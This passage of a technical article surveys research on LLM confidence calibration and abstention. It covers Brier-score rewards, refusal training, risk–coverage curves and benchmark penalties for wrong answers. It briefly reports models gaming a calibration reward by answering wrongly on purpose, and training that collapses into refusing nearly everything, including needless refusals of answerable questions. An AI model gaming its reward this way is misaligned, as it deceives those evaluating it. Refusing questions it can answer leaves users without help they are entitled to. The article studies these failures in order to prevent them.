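Newer models can also state badly inflated numbers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models label texts and state their confidence, then tried to correct the numbers using 1,000 labelled examples. On one task, these were the ECEs:

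| Model | Stated confidence | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.624 | 0.351 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.446 | 0.327 | 0.007 |

Temperature scaling failed here because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model says 80% and is right 15% of the time, even an infinite temperature leaves the confidence 35 points too high. Platt scaling can also shift all the confidences up or down, so it can bring that 80% below 50%. Its tiny ECE doesn't show that the model's stated confidences were informative, because Platt scaling could get the same ECE by ignoring them and assigning every answer the model's overall success rate.

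The confidence a model expresses in words can be harder to correct than its probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that chat models were more likely to express certainty than doubt even at the maximum temperature. Confidence can also depend on who appears to have written the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites 2026 work in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. The answer is equally likely to be true in both cases, so at least one confidence level must be wrong.

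## Training a model to abstain or to state its confidence

Asking a model for its confidence gives uneven results, as the previous section showed. A developer can also train a model to report its confidence accurately, or to abstain when its confidence is low. This training can reduce false statements while bringing the model's confidence closer to how often it is right.

### Why a Brier term makes honesty pay

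Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability $p$ of being right. As the previous section showed, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else favours guessing over abstaining, however small $p$ is. This reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

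$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance $p$ of being right, so the model gets the highest expected reward for an answer by stating that chance. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

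Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, one with a 30% chance of being right and one with a 20% chance:

| Response | Average reward without the Brier term | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% answer, stated with 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| The 30% answer, stated with 30% confidence | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| The 20% answer, stated with 20% confidence | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, stated with 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

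The new reward doesn't reduce false answers by itself, because the model still answers every question. Damani and colleagues give an example of models asked to name the winner of a 2018 oceanography award. The model trained with the Brier term gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, and one trained without it gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The low confidence score is useful only if a reader takes it into account or a program withholds low-confidence answers.

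### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could get the maximum reward for wrong answers. If the reward is only the Brier score, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being correct gets an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$. This is −0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was perfect.

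If the Brier term has weight $k$, an honest model's expected reward is $p - kp(1-p)$, which increases with $p$ over the whole range only if $k$ is at most 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. It also reports that rewards that violate the condition can lead models to answer some questions in real datasets wrongly to look calibrated.

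At $k = 1$, which Damani and colleagues use, the incentive to answer hard questions correctly is very weak. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving correctness more weight than the Brier term.

Log loss is riskier than the Brier score because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logs and equal weights on correctness and log loss, a model that accurately reports its chance of being right gets a negative reward on average whenever that chance is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, which is better. Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which a model is shown up to five draws from five options and must predict the next one. The model trained with log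 loss almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was zero, while the model trained with the Brier term was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the log-loss model did not fail in this way, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than the Brier model's (59.5% against 62.1%).

### Accuracy and calibration in *Beyond Binary Rewards*

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and its confidence in the answer. They trained a second copy on 15,000 maths problems.

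The table compares these models with the base model and with models trained only on whether the answer was right. The "other tasks" are datasets not used in training.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
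| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | – | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on the trained tasks it lowered the ECE, because accuracy rose. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model reported close to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so its ECE of 0.37 is just its error rate. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50). With the Brier term, the AUROC was 0.69, so the improvement in calibration didn't come only from reporting lower confidence.

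Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty cut its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the Brier-trained model's responses raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

#### Unfamiliar questions

The ECE averaged 0.21 on other tasks but varied widely among them. The model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.34 on SimpleQA and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right.

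On CommonsenseQA, the ordinarily trained model had a much lower ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues point out that this was a coincidence, since a model that is always nearly certain will look calibrated on easy questions. The ordinarily trained model's AUROC there was still 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the Brier-trained model.

They also found that on unfamiliar tasks the Brier-trained model could assign high confidence to contradictory answers. When they sampled several responses to a question, the confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

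### Averaging over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same reward, starting instead from the behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues propose. They rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, where $t$ is the confidence threshold. As with the original points, the model does best by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds $t$.

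Now suppose the model always gives an answer with a confidence $q$, and a program shows the answer only if $q$ is above the user's threshold. The program would show it at every threshold below $q$ and abstain at every threshold above. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

$$\int_0^q (2y-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qy - q^2 = y - (q-y)^2$$

This is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. At a stated confidence of 70%, a right answer receives a reward of 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. Training a model to report its confidence honestly is therefore the same as training it to abstain well at every threshold at once. Weighting the thresholds unequally produces other rewards, including one that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1 and resembles log loss.

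#### A small model against larger ones

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems, and prompted larger 2025 models to state their confidence on the same set. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy and improvement that Wu and colleagues report, assuming natural logs. The final column averages over all thresholds.

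| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Right answers per wrong one, always answering | Right answers per wrong one, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Same, right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Same, with Brier term | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
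| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 2.13 | 2.61 |

The small model was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, and abstention more than doubled its ratio of right to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues report that it surpassed leading models in this respect, which is true of its AUROC and of how much its ratio improved. But GPT-5 still had a higher ratio because it solved many more problems.

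Accuracy and calibration need not improve together. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate than o4-mini but much more overconfident. On SimpleQA, the Brier-trained small model still got about 6% right after training, but its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46, even though the training had covered only maths. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from facts.

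They describe the calibration error of 0.46 on SimpleQA as on par with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini's was 0.45, but Grok 4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10. An error of 0.46 is also large in absolute terms, since a model that reported 6% confidence on every question would have had a calibration error near zero.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and its prediction can serve as a confidence. This confidence transferred less well. Its smoothed ECE was 0.06 on BeyondAIME, the lowest of any method, but 0.67 on SimpleQA.

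#### Confidence in each step

Wu and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, using only whether the final answer was right as the training signal. One version multiplied the step confidences to get an overall confidence. Ten steps at 80% give 11% overall, so a wrong solution could have a suitably low overall confidence while every step still had a fairly high one. Another version used the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence, which encourages the model to single out its weakest step. This version worked better for individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 for multiplication.

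### Making abstention part of the training

A developer can instead reward the model for abstaining during training. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $a$, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds $a$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But each value of $a$ trains the model for a single threshold.

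Wu and colleagues first tried to cover every threshold by putting $t$ in the prompt and varying it during training, but the model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold. It refused too often even at $t = 0$, where mistakes carried no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to the training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong response loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, but after the division the wrong responses score −1 and the abstentions +1 in both cases. He and colleagues found that most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards, and in such groups the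 size of the penalty has no effect on the final scores.

The method leaves out the division. It also gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because otherwise the largest penalties would dominate. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. If we treat these averages as one set of questions, wrong answers fell from 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from 55% to 41%. The model responded to the threshold, but its 81% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 was below the required 90%.

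#### Collapse into refusal

Training with penalties can also make a model refuse nearly everything, as Che and colleagues explain. If a model answers with probability $a$, the effect of a training step on the decision to answer is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which approaches zero as $a$ does. Penalties on hard questions push $a$ down. Because the same parameters control the decision on every question, $a$ also falls on easy questions, and the reward for answering them then has too little effect to raise it again.

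The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because its effect on the decision is scaled by the same factor $a(1-a)$. The formula for reward training in the previous section gives the best possible model, which would answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. Che and colleagues prove that training reaches roughly that result when each question has its own parameter, but training can miss it when questions share parameters.

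They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. The collapse did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

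The collapse is hard to notice because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. It happens only when answering every question in the training mixture loses points on average, and Che and colleagues built their mixture that way. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the result may not carry over to refusals in free text. To avoid the collapse, they make the model answer every question during training, train its confidence with a Brier term, and have it abstain only when the system is in use.

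### Teaching refusals by example

Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain, by using "I don't know" as the target response to some questions. These have to be questions that this particular model can't answer. General training text in which people admit ignorance doesn't help much, for the reasons given in the earlier section on rare facts.

In *R-Tuning* (2023), as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the developer first finds the questions that the model gets wrong, then trains the model to refuse them. In tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, models trained with R-Tuning were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than ordinarily tuned models were on all the questions. We would expect some of this gain from skipping hard questions. But the untuned models also did well on the questions that the R-Tuning models chose to answer, which suggests that the R-Tuning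 models had learned to recognise what they already knew. Their confidence was also better calibrated.

Training examples that don't match the model's knowledge can do harm. If the developer marks Einstein's birthday as unknown when the model knows it, the model learns to withhold facts it has. It learns to state dates without evidence if the developer supplies a birthday it has never seen, such as Alexa Wilkins's. A dataset that suits one model may therefore be wrong for a larger one.

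Finding out what a model knows is also difficult. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a test with one attempt will label the question as unknown 40% of the time. These labels can go out of date, because further training changes what the model knows.

A model that uses retrieval may be able to answer a question only when it has the right document, so Zhou and colleagues also put documents in the training prompts and use a refusal as the target only when the model doesn't know the answer even with the documents. Other developers use preference training, which *TIAR* (2026) describes as collecting several responses to each question and teaching the model to choose "I don't know" from them.

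### Answering less specifically

A model that is uncertain of an exact answer may still be able to give a useful, less specific one. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method that makes answers vaguer until they are likely enough to be true. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which is wrong. A vaguer answer, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The vaguest, a major cultural centre of Ukraine, was right.

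The method has four steps:

- Sample 100 answers to the question and group them by meaning.
- Start with the most common answer and add the ones closest to it, forming larger and larger sets.
- Have a language model write a statement that covers each set but excludes the remaining answers.
- Use a separate collection of questions with known answers to find how large a share of the samples a statement must cover to reach the desired accuracy.

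On SimpleQA, this made a small Llama model's answers true more often than GPT-4o's, whose accuracy was 38.2%. But the grading accepted any relevant statement consistent with the correct answer, so the small model had an easier task. Jiang and colleagues also found that the statements carried steadily less information as accuracy rose. Prompting a model to be vaguer did not give the same control and often produced statements with little content.

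One study found that vaguer answers were true more often than the answers left after abstention. It compared the two methods by matching the share of questions declined with the share of sampled answers covered. These are different quantities, so the size of the advantage depends on the choice to match them.

A less specific answer helps only when the model has partial knowledge. In the birthday example, the calibrated predictor assigns every date the same probability. Naming a month would be right about 8% of the time, and a statement with a 90% chance of being true would have to cover 329 of the 365 days, which is less useful than saying "I don't know."

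### Lost answers and needless refusals

Even a perfectly calibrated model loses some right answers when it abstains. Suppose it has 90% confidence on 50 questions and 30% on another 50. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines 50 questions, 15 of which it would have got right. Recalibrating the model wouldn't recover those 15 without adding wrong answers, because they have the same 30% confidence as the other 35.

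A refusal is needless when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold for answering. Wu and colleagues check for needless refusals by making the model answer the questions it declined. At a threshold of 50%, fewer than half of those answers should be right. Their Brier-trained model nearly met this standard on BeyondAIME, while several larger models declined too often at low thresholds.

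Rewarding abstention may also slow learning. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to decline hard questions may miss the chance to get better at them.

Training for calibration can damage other abilities too. Damani and colleagues trained one model on supervised examples of uncertainty analysis, then on maths with the Brier term. Of their maths-trained models, it was the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

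### The unmeasured effect on text prediction

Neither Damani and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report how well their trained models predict ordinary text, or how far the models' probabilities moved from those of the starting model. Wu and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood, but it measures how well the stated confidence predicts whether an answer is right, not how well the model predicts text. Both groups also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their experiments show that stated confidence can better match whether answers are right while accuracy holds steady, but they don't show how the training affects calibration to text.

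The previous section used a question with two possible answers, which writers give 60% and 40% of the time, and each answer is right as often as writers give it. With the Brier term and no penalty for moving away from the base model, the best policy is to always give the first answer and state 60% confidence. Wrong answers fall from 48% to 40%, and the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the generative miscalibration of the answers rises from 0 to 0.4, and their log loss on the original text is infinite, because the model never gives an answer that writers give 40% of the time.

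## How to evaluate the trade-off

To see the whole trade-off, an evaluator has to measure in one experiment how many false answers an intervention removes and how it affects the model's correct answers, confidence and predictions of ordinary text. Most of the studies in the earlier sections measured only some of these.

### Comparing a model before and after

The procedure below works for any intervention with an adjustable setting, such as the sampling temperature, the steering strength, the size of a training penalty or the confidence below which a program abstains.

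1. Choose at least five strengths, including zero, which leaves the model unchanged.
2. At each strength, ask the model the same questions and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.
3. Get a confidence for every answer, using the same method each time. Record the average confidence, the ECE and the AUROC next to the accuracy.
4. Measure log loss on ordinary text that the model hasn't trained on.
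5. Measure log loss on statements of rare facts and of common facts, separately.
6. Plot the share of false answers against each cost in turn: right answers lost, calibration error and the three log losses.

Comparing methods at a single strength can mislead. Suppose one method cuts false answers from 40% of questions to 30% and loses 2 points of right answers, while another cuts them to 20% and loses 6. These results aren't enough to tell which method is better. If the first method lost 10 points when turned up enough to reach 20% as well, the second would be the better choice, and the plots would show this.

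Each intervention also needs a control. For steering, the control can be a random direction, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. For training, it can be ordinary training for the same number of steps, with several random seeds for each version. The evaluator should choose the intervention's strength on one set of questions and report results on another, because the best of ten settings will look good partly by luck.

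Truncated sampling makes log loss infinite, so we can't plot it. We can instead report the share of tokens in human text that get zero probability, along with the log loss on the rest.

### Log loss on rare and common facts

If an intervention only removes unsupported guesses, log loss should rise on rare facts and hardly move on common ones. If it also rises on common facts, that suggests the intervention is suppressing correct answers or introducing new errors.

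A developer can sort facts by how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer. An outside evaluator usually can't search the training data, but can fine-tune the model on invented facts and control how often each appears, as Miao and Kearns did with biographies.

It is important to score the whole human reply and not only the words that state the fact. In the birthday example, suppose every reply with a date begins "She was born on". The loss on the true reply then has two parts, here in nats:

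| Model | Loss on "She was born on" | Loss on "20 May" |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated predictor | 0.11 | 5.90 |
| Abstainer | 4.61 | 5.90 |
| Confident guesser | 0.11 | 10.40 |

If an evaluator supplies the opening words and scores only the date, the score shows no penalty for abstaining. Scoring the whole reply shows the penalty, but the abstainer and the confident guesser both get about 10.5 nats. Reporting the two parts separately distinguishes them, because the abstainer loses 4.5 nats on the decision to give a date and the guesser loses 4.5 nats on which date it gives.

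### Paired comparisons

Since the model answers the same questions before and after, we can compare the results question by question. This makes small changes much easier to detect.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 50% to 47%. If the two figures came from separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change would be about ±4.4 points, so the fall could easily be chance. If they came from the same questions, and 50 answers went from right to wrong while 20 went from wrong to right, the interval would be only ±1.6 points, and the fall would be clearly real.

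Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test in their *Nature* article. The test uses the difference between the two scores on each question. If the intervention had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. For each comparison, a program therefore flips the signs at random 200,000 times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

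Questions about the same person, or tokens from the same document, aren't independent. Treating every token as independent would make the confidence interval for log loss far too narrow. A bootstrap accounts for the dependence by drawing people or documents at random, with replacement, keeping all the questions or tokens from each, and recalculating the result a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those results is the 95% confidence interval.

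### Risk and coverage

A model can make fewer errors by learning more facts, by getting better at detecting its wrong answers, or by answering fewer questions. Risk–coverage curves help separate these causes. They plot the share of the model's answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage).

To draw the curve, we make the model answer everything, sort the answers by confidence and lower the bar one answer at a time. Here is an invented model with ten questions:

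| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | Right | 60% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | Right | 80% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 0.40 |

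The area under the curve is the average of the last column, 0.19. A model with the same six right answers and four wrong ones would have an area of 0.11 if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one. If it ranked them at random, its area would average 0.40, since on average 40% of its answers would be wrong at any coverage. This model's ranking is therefore closer to perfect than to random.

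The area also depends on accuracy. A model that gets nine questions out of ten right, but whose confidence is unrelated to which answer is wrong, has an average area of 0.10. This is slightly better than the 0.11 for a model that ranks its answers perfectly but has 60% accuracy. To compare how well two models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, we can subtract the best possible area at each model's accuracy from its actual area, or use the AUROC.

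The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore complements a calibration measure but can't replace one.

#### Fewer errors at lower coverage

Now suppose a developer trains the ten-question model to abstain. It declines five questions and gets four of the other five right, so its risk falls from 40% to 20%. But the table shows that the original model already had a risk of 20% at a coverage of 50%, so a program that showed only that model's five most confident answers would have done just as well without any training. The lower risk is therefore not evidence that the trained model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better than before.

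The training may still be useful, because the original model produced all four falsehoods and the new one produces only one. But the training moved the model along its curve without lowering the curve.

Refusing questions at random can also make a model look better. If the original model declined each question on a coin toss, its false answers would fall on average from 40% of all questions to 20%, but its risk, the share of its answers that are false, would stay at 40%.

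A fair test compares the two models' risk at the same coverage. This requires making the trained model answer the questions it declined, with a confidence for each, so that its risk can be measured across the full range of coverage.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A curve shows every possible trade-off between errors and coverage, but ranking models on a leaderboard requires a single number. Penalty scoring produces one by setting a fixed penalty for each error. It uses the point system described earlier for behavioural calibration, in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points at a confidence threshold of $t$.

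Here are the scores of the ten-question model if it answers only when its confidence is above the threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty | Right | Wrong | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −30 |

The score at 0.9 is higher than at 0.75 only because one wrong answer had a confidence of exactly 0.90. Ten questions are too few for a real test because chance details like this can change the result.

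Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing errors to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. They add the idea of stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model that doesn't know the penalty has to guess it, and may lose points for misjudging the penalty rather than the facts.

An evaluator can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version, so the two encourage the same behaviour. For example, giving 75% credit for abstaining is equivalent to deducting 3 points for an error.

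Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair one that contains hallucinations.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, and GPT-4.1 graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

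The method was the consistency rule described in the birthday example, in which the program abstains if two answers to the same question disagree. They applied it to four models in February 2026. Each cell below gives the average score without the rule, then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, told to guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
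| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The rule lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who cared about that measure would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the rule raised every model's score.

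The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the rule cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% and right answers by 7 percentage points, so it raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point (7/30). For Gemini 3 Pro, it cut wrong answers by 19 percentage points and right answers by 10, so the break-even penalty is about half a point.

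Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the method. The results support this less directly than the conclusion suggests. The rule also raised every score in the second column, where the models didn't know about the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. The stated rubric made the difference only where there was no penalty, and there the experiment used another method. Because the models had instructions never to abstain, the program picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in the third column come from that choice, not from abstention.

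Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour. With a penalty of 1 and without the rule, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. In all but one case, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the rule, so each would have done better by declining every question.

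All four models ran with default settings, so the experiment was not a controlled comparison of them. The rule needs at least three model calls per question, two to answer and one to judge, while the baseline needs one. Kalai and colleagues also didn't measure stated confidence or log loss on text, so the experiment covers only one side of the trade-off.

#### A reversed ranking

Kalai and colleagues also used SimpleQA to compare two smaller OpenAI models, without the consistency rule:

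| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both models are told to guess. Both differences are statistically significant. The first ranking reflected how often the models guessed rather than how much factual knowledge they had.

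The table also gives two points on GPT-5-mini's risk–coverage curve: 57% risk at 37% coverage, and 78% risk at nearly 100% coverage. If its answers to the questions it attempted at 37% coverage stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it was good at selecting which questions to decline. We can't conclude that o4-mini is worse at this, because it answered almost everything under both instructions. That gives only one point on its curve, and at that coverage the two models' risks were nearly equal.

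Settings can affect results as much as the choice of model. In their earlier summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 63% here. An evaluator should therefore run both versions of a model under the same settings rather than take the figures for one from a published table.

#### When users don't state a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated confidence threshold are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess too often when none is given. An evaluator can check for this by running the same questions with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers.

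The right penalty also depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that unstated penalties, chosen to suit each question, could test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They also describe the division into right, wrong and declined as deliberately simple, and it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1832".

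### What the errors are divided by

Two reports can describe the same results and give very different "hallucination rates". Here are GPT-5's wrong answers in the SimpleQA experiment, divided in three ways:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 44% | 14% |
| Questions answered | 47% | 25% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 86% | 24% |

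The last row gives the definition used by AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version, v1.1, has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

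The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so right answers don't count at all. To convert it to a share of all questions, we multiply it by the share not answered correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 0.11 × 0.42, or 4.6%, of all questions.

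You can do the same for other models with results on v1.1 from late 2026. The test also has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The figures marked "about" come from combining this score with the other published numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
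| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 had fewer such questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra but no accuracy figure. It ranks the model's accuracy second to Fable 5.2's, which puts it between about 65% and 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore wrong on about 12% to 21% of all questions.

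Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have admitted to not knowing. This is only approximate. A model that answered every question and got 95% right would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because all its failures would be wrong answers. Yet if it was 95% confident in each answer, it would have been right to answer whenever the required confidence was 95% or lower. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

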